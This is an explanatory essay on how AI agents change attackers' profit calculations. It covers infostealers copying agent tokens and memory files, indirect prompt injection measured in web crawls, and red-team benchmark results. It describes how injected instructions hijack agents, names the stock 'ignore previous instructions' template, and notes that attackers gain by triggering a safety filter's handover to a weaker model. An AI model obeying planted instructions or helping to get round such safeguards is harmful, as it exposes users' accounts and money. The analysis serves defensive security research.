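# How the spread of AI agents changes the economics of cybercrime and the choice of targets

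## How a profit-seeking attacker decides whether an attack pays

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as running commands, browsing the web, sending email or paying for things. OpenAI has opened one such agent, Dots, to customers on its $20-a-month plan. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots and Meta's competing product, Muse, were already popular with consumers in October (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*).

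An agent needs its user's files, logins and sometimes money to do its work, and criminals break into computers to get the same things. The spread of agents could therefore change whom criminals attack, and how often. Whether it does depends on what an attack costs, how often it works, and how much money it brings in, all of which a criminal has to estimate roughly right. Researchers studied this calculation long before AI agents existed, and most of their reasoning still applies.

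### What an agent holds and can do

Suppose Ruth, a piano teacher who runs her business from one laptop, installs an AI agent and gives it full access so that it doesn't have to ask for each file. It can open her documents, including invoices and a scanned passport, and control her browser, where she is logged in to her webmail, her bank and several shops. She also connects it to her calendar and WhatsApp. For each, the agent keeps an access token, a stored string that lets software use an account without a fresh login. Its memory holds notes on her habits and her pupils' parents, along with transcripts of her requests. On an ordinary morning, it moves two lessons, writes to the parents and orders sheet music on her card.

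The documentation for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can run on their own machines, suggests that this picture is fair. According to *Secrets, storage, and logs*, OpenClaw writes WhatsApp credentials, access tokens for connected services and transcripts of past sessions to disk. The transcripts can include private messages and pasted secrets, and any program that can read the user's files can read them. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that the model can also reach any accounts the browser is logged into.

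Much of this was on Ruth's laptop before the agent. Her passport scan and her browser's cookies, the small files that keep her logged in to websites, would have interested a thief ten years ago. The agent adds new tokens, a written record of her life in one folder, and a running program that acts on the text it reads. Products differ in how much of this they keep on her own disk. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud and can pay with one-time card numbers, so shops never see the real card.

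### Steering the agent, or copying its tokens

A criminal can abuse Ruth's agent either by steering it while it works for her or by copying its tokens and using them elsewhere.

Steering works because language models have no built-in way to reliably separate material to read from instructions to follow. When the agent opens a web page or an email for Ruth, the model receives that text along with her request. An attacker can therefore place instructions in content that the agent is likely to read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. An agent that follows such instructions while still running for its owner is a hijacked agent. After its first experiments on the problem, the US standards agency NIST wrote that many agents were vulnerable.

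The attacker who steers Ruth's agent needs neither her password nor malware on her laptop. But he can do only what the agent can do, and only while it runs, and he has to get past any checks its maker has added. OpenAI says on its help page for *ChatGPT agent* that the agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and has a mode that requires the user to watch on certain sites. It also says these measures do not remove all the risk.

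Criminals have long stolen data with infostealers, malware that copies passwords, cookies, tokens and files from a computer and sends them to its operator. The data from one computer is called a log, and criminals often sell it as a unit. A copied token can be more useful than a copied password because the service issued it after Ruth had passed any second check, such as a code on her phone, and whoever presents the token skips that check. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), a summary of research by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes attackers using copied tokens this way.

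At least one documented case involves a personal agent. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, found that malware had taken an OpenClaw user's agent memory files, the private key that identifies the user's device, and the gateway token. The malware took the files with a general routine that looks for promising file types and folder names, not a module built for OpenClaw. This is a single infection, and Hudson Rock described what a thief could do with the files, not what this thief did. The gateway token, for example, gives remote control of the agent only if the user has left its network port exposed.

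Hudson Rock expected malware authors to write dedicated modules before long, and they now have for coding assistants. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that new versions of the Aoki infostealer target those products' keys and tokens. Thieves can also reach AI services hosted in the cloud, because users still sign in from a computer. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) relays a warning from Anthropic that infostealers were taking the cookies that keep people signed in to Claude, its AI service, and that thieves were using up the owners' paid allowance.

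### The profit condition

All this establishes that criminals can abuse agents. It does not establish that they will bother with Ruth's.

Security textbooks traditionally start with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works. Alice is safe only if she blocks every possible attack. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that this model cannot describe the whole internet. It had two billion users at the time, so even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Most people also ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed. Herley's explanation is that most attackers want to make money. They have to choose a target, get in, and turn the access into cash, and their average gain per attempt, counting failures, has to exceed the cost of all three steps.

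Herley writes this as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the expected gain and C the cost. It helps to split both terms up. Suppose a criminal attacks N people. A share p of the attempts succeed, and each success brings a net gain of v. The campaign has a fixed cost F, which the criminal pays however many people it reaches (renting malware, setting up servers), and a further cost c for each attempt. The attack pays only if

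N·p·v > F + N·c

Dividing both sides by N·p, the number of successes, gives

v > F/(N·p) + c/p

The right-hand side is the cost per compromise, which is the attacker's total spending divided by the number of compromises. A compromise here means the attacker gains use of someone's machine, account or agent.

The gain v is an average over all compromises, including the worthless ones. If one stolen log in fifty brings in $1,000 and the rest bring in nothing, v is $20. The gain is counted after the cash-out, the step that turns stolen access into money the attacker can keep. Herley thought outsiders badly underrated that step. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so thieves need money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule lasts for one or two transfers. In his account, the supply of mules limits bank fraud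 far more than the supply of passwords does, which helps to explain why criminals were then paying only 10 to 18 cents for an infected computer. The inequality holds for any v, but Herley's low estimate of what access is worth needs checking against newer evidence, because he was writing before ransomware gangs routinely collected large payments in cryptocurrency.

Here are two campaigns, each at two sizes. All the figures are invented.

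| Campaign | People attacked (N) | Success rate (p) | Fixed cost (F) | Cost per attempt (c) | Compromises | Total cost | Cost per compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $0.0001 | 100 | $2,100 | $21 |
| Mass email, doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $0.0001 | 200 | $2,200 | $11 |
| Researched by hand | 20 | 1 in 4 | $200 | $100 | 5 | $2,200 | $440 |
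| Researched by hand, doubled | 40 | 1 in 4 | $200 | $100 | 10 | $4,200 | $420 |

If a compromise is worth $15, the mass email to a million people brings in $1,500 but loses $600 after costs. Sending it to two million people brings in $3,000 and makes a profit of $800. The campaign breaks even at about 1.43 million people. But if p·v is smaller than c, each attempt loses money on average, so a larger campaign loses more.

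Doubling the size of the hand-researched campaign helps little because its cost per compromise can never fall below c/p, which is $400. The minimum for the mass email is $1.

The success rate p divides both terms of the formula, so doubling it halves the cost per compromise in every row. Halving the cost per attempt lowers the cost per compromise from $440 to $240 for the 20-person campaign, but only from $21 to $20.50 for the million-person mailing. A tool that saves labour is therefore worth a great deal to a criminal who researches each victim by hand and very little to a spammer.

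The condition describes which attacks can continue at scale for years. Criminals do not have to do the arithmetic explicitly, and many presumably lose money.

### Why most people meet only mass attacks

The mass email is a scalable attack, meaning that its cost barely rises with the number of people attacked. Herley counts an attack as scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with spam, phishing and web pages that infect their visitors' browsers. The hand-researched campaign is a targeted attack, which needs separate effort for each victim, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. Any attack that cannot be fully automated is also targeted, and Herley reckons that this covers most types of attack, even though the ones people see every day are scalable. Some frauds start as scalable attacks and become targeted ones. The email from a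 Nigerian prince goes to millions of people at almost no cost, but someone must then spend time on each reply.

Mass spam can reach far more people than a targeted attack for the same money. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumed that it only broke even. For the same $2,800, a targeted attacker who spends one hour per victim at the US minimum wage can reach 386 people, or one person for roughly every 900,000 spam emails.

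A higher success rate does not close a gap of that size. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one that used information about them, a 4.5-fold improvement. So the targeted attacker has to go after people who are worth much more than average. If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker whose victims are each worth 1,000 times as much still needs ten times the success rate to match the takings. She also has to be able to identify these people. The smaller their share of the population, known as the victim density, the more of her effort goes on people who yield nothing.

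Wealth is concentrated, which suits the attacker in one respect. But it also means that she should ignore nearly everyone, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

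The advice for the mass attacker is the reverse. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley said in a workshop talk covered by Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). But an attack that reaches millions alerts defenders and leads other criminals to copy it. As more of them steal the same kind of thing, its price falls.

Ruth is not rich, so no attacker will spend a day researching her. She can still be reached by an infostealer hidden in a free download, or by an instruction planted on a page that thousands of people's agents read. Either attack costs the attacker about the same whether or not she is among the victims.

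### Who does what in the trade

Few criminals do all of this alone. A malware seller writes an infostealer and rents it out, for as little as a few hundred dollars a month according to IntelFusions. An operator rents it, spreads it and collects the logs. Wiz's researchers found one such infostealer disguised as files for the games Roblox and Valorant. A log market puts the logs on sale. An access broker looks for working ways into companies, in logs or by other means, and sells them on. The buyer at the end turns the access into money, perhaps by emptying accounts, extorting an employer or LLMjacking, which means using or reselling someone else's paid AI service or computing power without permission. Each of them has a separate profit condition, and the price one charges is a cost to the next. For an operator who sells logs, v is what a log fetches. He doesn't need to know how to use the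 tokens from Ruth's agent, as long as somebody further along will pay more for a log that contains them. Herley suspected that the specialists who sell services to other criminals keep much of the money.

### Attackers who are not after money

Herley applies the profit condition only to attackers who want money, which excludes spies, saboteurs, stalkers and people with a grudge. Many of these attackers need only access and don't have to turn it into money. Herley gives the example of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*. His attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices, though no market would have paid them much for this. An intelligence service that wants one diplomat's correspondence will likewise spend far more to get it than any criminal buyer would offer.

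Such people do face someone close to the textbook's persistent Mallory, and a low market price for stolen access does not protect them. An agent's memory might interest these attackers more than it interests a thief, since it records whom its owner meets and what they discuss. Herley left to later research the question of which people these attackers put at greatest risk.

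## Three views of what AI agents do to attackers' profits

AI agents could change every term in the profit condition, and people who study cybercrime disagree about most of them. Some expect agents to make it cheaper to compromise targets and to increase the amount attackers take. Others give reasons to think the limits that protected most people before agents will continue to protect them. A few worry more about a single enormous theft than about the average one, because many agents may depend on the same platform. Each view combines the work of several people, not all of whom would accept every part of it.

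### Agents make compromise cheaper and richer

Suppose a thief copies the cookies from Ruth's browser. He can open some of her accounts, but he would have to read her email to learn which accounts matter and whom she pays. If he also copies her AI agent's folder, he can find much of this in the agent's notes and transcripts.

Rubín, who leads a threat research team at the security company Gen Digital, calls these two things access and context in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, and argues that the danger comes from an attacker finding them together. He writes mostly about coding assistants. Developers connect these assistants to code repositories, databases and cloud services, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools. The assistants' settings files sometimes contain reusable keys. The transcripts may describe the structure of a company's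 software, its known faults and the people who work on it, which could save an attacker days of research. Hudson Rock made a similar point about the stolen OpenClaw files: malware that was probably after ordinary passwords had "inadvertently struck gold".

If this is right, v rises because a log gives access to more accounts, and c falls for buyers looking for particular victims because they have less research to do.

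Stealing the extra files takes almost no work. The operators of many infostealers send them a list of files to collect. Once an operator learns where a new agent keeps its tokens, he adds a line to the list, and computers he infected months ago may start sending him the new files. He doesn't have to rebuild the malware or infect anybody again. Rubín found that several infostealers already collect coding assistants' files in this way. He also notes that not every infostealer takes updates like this, that some products' files need special decoding, and that a stolen token may expire soon or give access to very little.

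Attackers can also steer an agent with planted instructions. Google's security researchers say criminals mostly avoided this in the past because it was difficult and manipulated AI systems often could not carry out the instructions reliably. They think this could change soon, because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to use their own agents to cut costs. The researchers expect more and better attempts, although their scan of the public web found mainly pranks and experiments.

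Even a small rise in value could matter, because some campaigns are only slightly unprofitable. In the hypothetical mailing to a million people, each compromise cost $21 and brought in $15. If agent tokens raise the average takings by $7, to $22, the campaign makes $100 instead of losing $600. That gives the criminal a reason to run it, and the malware will also infect people who have never installed an agent.

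But if only one infected computer in ten has an agent on it, the tokens have to bring in $70 from each of those computers. This is the weakest step in the argument, because Rubín shows that operators collect the files and describes ways to make money from them but gives no prices.

### The old constraints still bind

Florêncio and Herley start *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* with a puzzle. One survey found that 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% of people lose money to criminals.

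Their explanation is that someone who attacks a crowd earns the crowd's average. In the dog's-name example, they suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program could find the name online for 1% of people, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. All three hold for one person in a million. If that person has $100 in her account, a thief has to try a million people to get it. Because the trick is simple, other criminals will try it too and end up in the same account. If a hundred of them do, each can expect $1.

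Florêncio and Herley wrote before people had agents like Ruth's, so applying their argument to agents is an inference. It might go like this, with invented figures. Out of a million people, 5% have an agent that browses the web. One in a hundred of those agents reads a page with a planted instruction, one in ten of those obeys it, and one in ten of those can spend money without asking. That leaves five people. At $200 each, the attack brings in $1,000, or $100 if banks and shops stop nine payments in ten. To make a profit, the attacker has to write an instruction that works, get it in front of agents and find someone to receive the money, all for less than $100. The result is sensitive to the guesses, though. If two of the steps succeed ten times as often, the attack brings in $10,000.

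They make a similar argument about stolen email accounts, which is relevant to Rubín's point about context. Some accounts let a thief into a bank account, because the bank sends password resets there. But the thief can't tell which ones until he has stolen them all, and most of the time he "simply gets to read a stranger's email". An agent's memory may usually be no more valuable, since most people's notes and requests are of no use to a thief.

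An attack also has to be worth more to a criminal than the alternatives. A criminal who tries to hijack a banking session while the customer is logged in has to be ready at the right moment, gets one chance, can take no more than the daily transfer limit, and can't sell the opportunity to anyone else. A stolen password has none of these drawbacks, so criminals have little reason to try the harder attack where a password is enough. An attacker who steers Ruth's agent is in much the same position as the session hijacker, while a thief with her tokens can use them until they expire or sell them.

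Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, turned the comparison between old and new methods into a formula. It concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an attacker in, and exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. An exploit that works on n computers, brings in r from each and costs c to develop or buy has a value of

n·r − c

As people update their software, n falls. The attacker adopts a new exploit only when its value, minus the cost of developing it, exceeds what the old one will still bring in. Say the old exploit should earn another $8,000 at no further cost, and a new one would earn $12,000 but cost $5,000 to develop. The attacker keeps the old one, because the new one would net only $7,000. Once updates have cut the old exploit's future earnings to $6,000, he switches.

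Allodi and Massacci tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers between 2009 and 2012. For each version of a program, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers took about two years to replace an exploit. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) extended the theory and concluded that once criminals are attacking one flaw in a program on a large scale, they will mostly leave its other flaws alone.

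Prices seem to matter too. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) entered a Russian criminal market under a false identity and compared exploit prices there with how widely criminals used the exploits. When the price doubled, the odds of large-scale use halved. Renting a ready-made kit for three weeks cost about $700 on average, against almost $3,000 for a package the buyer had to deploy himself. Many criminals rent the same few kits, which may be why they all attack the same flaws. The study covered one market with 38 packages on sale, and the Symantec data leave out flaws in Windows itself. Both studies also exclude attackers who target one particular victim.

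None of this research covers agents. If its findings extend to them, a criminal who already earns a living from infostealers has little reason to spend weeks learning to steer agents, so indirect prompt injection should stay uncommon among thieves until the older methods stop being profitable. But the same reasoning supports Rubín on one point: if collecting an agent's folder takes only one more line in a list, even criminals who avoid extra effort will do it. Both sides can therefore expect criminals to collect agent files, but they disagree about whether the files will earn much.

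Attackers' own use of AI could loosen these constraints by making new methods cheaper to develop. The security company Sophos argues in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI has so far mainly sped up familiar attacks. In May 2026 it found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against several security products. It judged that the agents had cut weeks of work to days. But the techniques were not new, and attackers still have to get into a network, move around in it and get the data out. Sophos says that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is "limited rather than absent". Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas studied how AI coding tools affect the cybercrime business and, according to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, found little change so far.

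### One platform may be worth one very large attack

The crowd of users that Florêncio and Herley describe is safe partly because its members are careless in different ways. If everyone were careless in the same way, one attack method would work on all of them. Agents could make users' weaknesses more alike, because millions of people might use the same product with the same model and settings.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out what this would mean for the financial system. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. In their model, an attack on the part that all the agents share reaches every agent, so the damage grows with the number of agents while the cost of breaking in stays the same. Above a certain number of agents, the shared part becomes the attacker's best target even though it is the best defended.

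They accept that ordinary criminals will often prefer small, poorly defended targets, which are more profitable for a thief than a big attack on a shared platform that brings police attention and perhaps retaliation. But they argue that attackers differ, and it takes only one with other priorities to attack the platform. A state preparing for a conflict, or someone who just wants to cause damage, may hardly care what the attack costs.

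Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the record of past incidents, mostly profitable crimes against smaller targets, is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose that in one year out of fifty somebody brings down the platform and does $10 billion of damage, and that in each of the other forty-nine years thieves take at most $100 million. The average loss over the worst 2% of years is then $10 billion, however much thieves take in the other years.

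The argument so far is about damage, and it needs another step to cover profit. The profit condition depends on the average return across attempts, which one rare success can be enough to make positive. Suppose a gang spends $2 million on each attempt to break into an agent platform, has a one in fifty chance of succeeding, and would make $200 million if it did. Its expected cost per compromise is $100 million, so the attempts are profitable on average. Yet there is about a two in three chance that the first twenty would all fail, and anyone looking at that record would think the attacks were unprofitable.

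Nagaraj and Lee don't take this step. They assume that a thief's takings level off as the damage grows, which is plausible because he would have to move money out of a great many accounts at once. To make $200 million, the gang would probably need a different plan, such as extorting one large payment from the company that runs the platform instead of collecting a million small ones. Nagaraj and Lee also don't estimate how likely any of this is. All their figures are illustrative, and they call finding real ones the central open problem.

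### Five questions on which the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about five things, the last of which is the adoption threshold, the share of users a product needs before attacking it is profitable. Most of the entries for the old constraints are inferred from research that predates agents.

| Question | Agents make compromise cheaper and richer | The old constraints still bind | One platform, one large attack |
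|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to get in? | Much less. Existing malware collects agent files for almost nothing, and planted text needs no malware. | Little changes. Copying agent files is cheap, but new methods such as steering agents rarely beat the old ones. | A lot for the platform itself, but the cost doesn't rise as more people use it. |
| What is the theft worth? | More on average, because a log opens more accounts and shows which ones matter. | More for a few victims. The average hardly moves. | Little per user, but the total grows with every user. |
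| Can thieves turn it into money? | More easily. They can resell AI accounts, and some agents can pay for things. | Not much more than before. Fraud checks and a shortage of money mules still limit them. | Perhaps through a single ransom. Some attackers don't need money. |
| How much labour does it take? | Less. Context replaces research, so more people become worth singling out. | AI speeds up the work, but finding good victims and cashing out remain slow. | A lot of skilled work once, and very little for each user. |
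| How many users does a product need? | Few, since adding it takes one line in a list. | Many. Until then its users escape, however weak it is. | Enough that the total prize outweighs the platform's defences. |

Difficulty cashing out can cancel attackers' other gains. If fraud checks and the number of available mules limit how much thieves can take, cheaper entry only gives them more stolen accounts than they can use, and the price of a log falls. Most criminals would then be no richer, even if Rubín is right about how easily they get the files and how much the files reveal.

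Some of these disagreements should have observable consequences. If agents make a stolen computer more valuable, buyers will pay more for a log with working agent tokens than for a similar log without them. If criminals are as work-averse as Allodi and his colleagues found, they will copy agent files for years before many of them try to steer agents. And if context and AI tools have cut the labour of a targeted attack, criminals should start to single out people like Ruth, whom they have so far attacked only in bulk.

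It is harder to test whether large attacks on shared platforms pay. We would expect a long period without one if they don't pay, but such a period is also likely if they pay only once in fifty attempts. With no case to study, the argument has to rest on estimates of how many people use a platform, what it would cost to break in, and how much of the potential proceeds a gang could collect.

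## Whether agents make it cheaper to break in

Researchers and AI developers have measured part of what it costs to break in. A criminal can gain use of Ruth's agent in three main ways. He can infect her laptop with an infostealer and copy the agent's files, plant instructions where the agent will read them, or put malicious code into software that she or the agent installs.

### The infostealer sets the price to beat

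Agents have not made infostealers easier to spread. Someone still has to run a malicious download, as people did when they thought they were getting files for Roblox. But the same infection can now also steal an agent's tokens and notes.

An operator who spends $300 renting an infostealer and $700 spreading it, and infects 2,000 computers, pays 50 cents per compromise. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented.) If one computer in ten has an agent on it, each of those costs him $5. If only one agent in ten can reach anything a thief would want, each useful agent costs him $50. But he would have run the campaign for the passwords alone, so the agents' files cost him almost nothing extra.

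Operators don't publish their accounts, so the cost of infecting a computer is uncertain. It must be less than the computer's log sells for, because people have made a living selling logs for years. When Herley was writing, an infected computer sold for 10 to 18 cents, so infecting one presumably cost less than that.

### What planted instructions are for

An attacker using indirect prompt injection could in principle publish one page and wait for agents to read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this has been tried. The researchers used an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news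 articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one address in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The additions are useful as examples but don't show how common injections are, because they searched for the phrases directly.

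The 15,387 cases fall into 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the cases. The most common template is an instruction for the model to ignore its previous instructions and return random numbers.

Very few of the injections seek money or secrets. The largest group, 8,894, tries to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage. A second group of 4,093 tells AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 try to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. About 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate. One injection can count in several of these groups. Only 13 try to extract data. Nine of those ask for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and four ask for secrets.

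Most of these texts come from website owners. In the Common Crawl sample, about four in five injections were in content that the site's operator had put there. Of the pages also found in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then, which fits a standing notice to bots better than a fraud. Thieves trying to reach agents cheaply would more likely plant text in comments on other people's busy pages. But only 220 injections in the sample came through comments and similar posts, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites.

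A careful thief might not appear in these counts. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login. A site can also show its instruction only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else. So 13 is a minimum, and we can't infer from it whether criminals have tried this and given up or haven't tried it yet.

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no totals and describes the data-theft cases as few. In those cases, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, the prompts told the AI to collect credentials and send them to an email address. Google also found no significant use of the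 data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, so criminals had mostly not copied them.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found cases with a clearer commercial motive in the company's monitoring data. The most elaborate one in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 hidden injection attempts meant to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. Another page imitated a betting site and contained instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the official one. A third tried to make an agent sign its user up for a paid plan. Other pages contained commands to delete a database or crash the computer, which would not make money for anyone.

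Unit 42 ranks these injections by what the attackers wanted, since it can rarely see whether one worked, and it knows of no confirmed case of the ad-check trick succeeding. The glasses seller already makes his money from people who buy the glasses, so he doesn't need anyone's agent or password. Fooling an ad checker would only bring him more buyers. Criminals who dislike extra work would probably start this way, by using injection to cut a cost in a fraud they already run.

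### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in all. In 81 runs, or 1.6%, the model followed the injection instead.

When the models received plain text with all the formatting stripped out, they complied in 3.9% of runs, and the three small models did so in 8%. Compliance fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and to 0.2% with the raw response from the server. The structure probably helps models resist because it shows that the page's author hid the text from human readers. But some of the drop occurred because the inputs were too long for some of the models, so 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw runs ended in errors before the model could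 comply.

These trials tested summarising, with no accounts or money at stake, so the 8% is not a rate of theft. The rate of theft could be lower, because a model might follow an injected instruction to answer in German but not one to email a password. It could also be higher, because most of the people who wrote these injections put in little effort, and a thief would test an injection before using it.

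Developers do test the harder case. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests. It includes results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, and it kept 1,804 that worked on several of them. The benchmark's 37 scenarios test whether an attacker can make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

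| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. This is Anthropic's own comparison, and Gray Swan may have tested the models under different protections. Still, if the gap is close to that large, an attacker's costs depend heavily on which model the victims use.

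### What repeated attempts buy

If every attempt had the same independent chance q of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)^k

Real attackers do worse than the formula predicts. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 34% and 63%. In some situations the attack fails however often it is repeated, so each further success costs the attacker more than the last.

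An attacker who doesn't care whose agent he hijacks can show one instruction to a great many agents, so his success depends on how often a single attempt works. Anthropic gives the example of one email with hidden text that goes to a thousand inboxes and reaches every agent that summarises them. An attacker who wants one particular person's agent has to keep trying on that person, and fifteen strange emails in one mailbox may attract attention.

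Either attacker can also practise first. If he has the same product as his victims, he can try hundreds of versions of an attack on his own copy and publish only the one that works. This adds to his fixed cost but raises his success rate on everyone he reaches afterwards. Anthropic's toughest tests come closest to measuring this. For coding and for computer use, where the agent operates a screen as a person would, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios it was then tested on. For browsing, professional testers wrote attacks that worked on an older Claude model, and Anthropic tried them on the newer ones. The results for Fable 5.1 are below, without and with Anthropic's extra protection against injection.

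| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeed | The same, protected | Scenarios with a success | The same, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

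Most agents on sale will never face an attacker this well prepared. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't see the setup they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The zero for browsing comes from 1,100 attempts, and even if those were independent, a true success rate of one in 400 could have produced it. At that rate, a thief who could target a million agent visits would succeed about 2,500 times. He would also be using new attacks, and tests with old ones can't show how well those would work.

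The two coding rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker's effort. Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded 57% of the time against the same model, up from 9% for the older attacker. When a safety filter finds a request to Fable 5.1 suspicious, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the newer attacker's successes were against Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An attacker therefore gains by triggering the handover to the weaker model.

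Attackers' success rate in computer use has fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attacker got past Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. By September, 200 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Cheap models matter too, because the small ones did worst in the summarising trials and a company serving millions of people has reason to use them. Anthropic, at least, has made progress with these as well, and *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the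 improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

### From a thousand visits to one useful hijack

To turn these rates into a price, suppose an attacker spends $400 writing an instruction, testing it and setting up a page. He then pays 10 cents for each agent that visits, for instance by buying advertisements that send people and their agents there. His total cost for a thousand visits is $500.

If 1% of the agents obey, he gets ten hijacked agents. Most are no use to him. One belongs to a student who uses it to summarise articles, and another asks its owner before it sends anything. If one agent in ten can reach something valuable and act on it without asking, the attacker ends up with one useful hijack, which has cost him $500. With F for the fixed cost, N for the number of visits, c for the cost of each visit, s for the share of agents that obey and g for the share with valuable permissions, the cost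 per useful hijack is

(F + N·c) / (N·s·g)

This is the earlier formula for the cost per compromise, with the success rate p split into s and g. The table shows how that cost changes for the same thousand visits.

| Share of agents that obey | Hijacked agents | Cost per useful hijack if 1% have valuable permissions | If 10% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
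| 1% | 10 | $5,000 | $500 | $100 |
| 8% | 80 | $625 | $62.50 | $12.50 |

The lowest rate comes from single attempts against Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark. The highest comes from small models reading plain text and is probably too high for theft.

The attacker's cost depends as much on what agents are permitted to do as on how often they obey the attacker. If a developer makes its model ten times harder to fool but its customers let their agents do ten times as much without asking, the attacker's cost doesn't change. Ruth gave her agent full access so that it wouldn't keep interrupting her, and other people probably do the same. The formula also treats the two shares as unrelated. The true cost is lower than the table shows if the people who grant the most access also tend to run the cheapest models, and higher if products with wide permissions get the best protection.

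Buying more visits lowers the attacker's cost per useful hijack only up to a point. If 1% of visits succeed and one hijacked agent in ten is useful, he needs 1,000 visits for each useful hijack. At 10 cents a visit, buying 100,000 visits cuts that cost from $500 to $104, but it can't fall below $100. To do better, he has to stop paying for visits, which he can do by getting his text onto a page that agents already read, such as the comments under a popular recipe. His only expense is then the fixed $400, and 8,000 visits would give him eight useful hijacks at $50 each. At a 0.1% success rate, he would need 80,000 visits for the same result.

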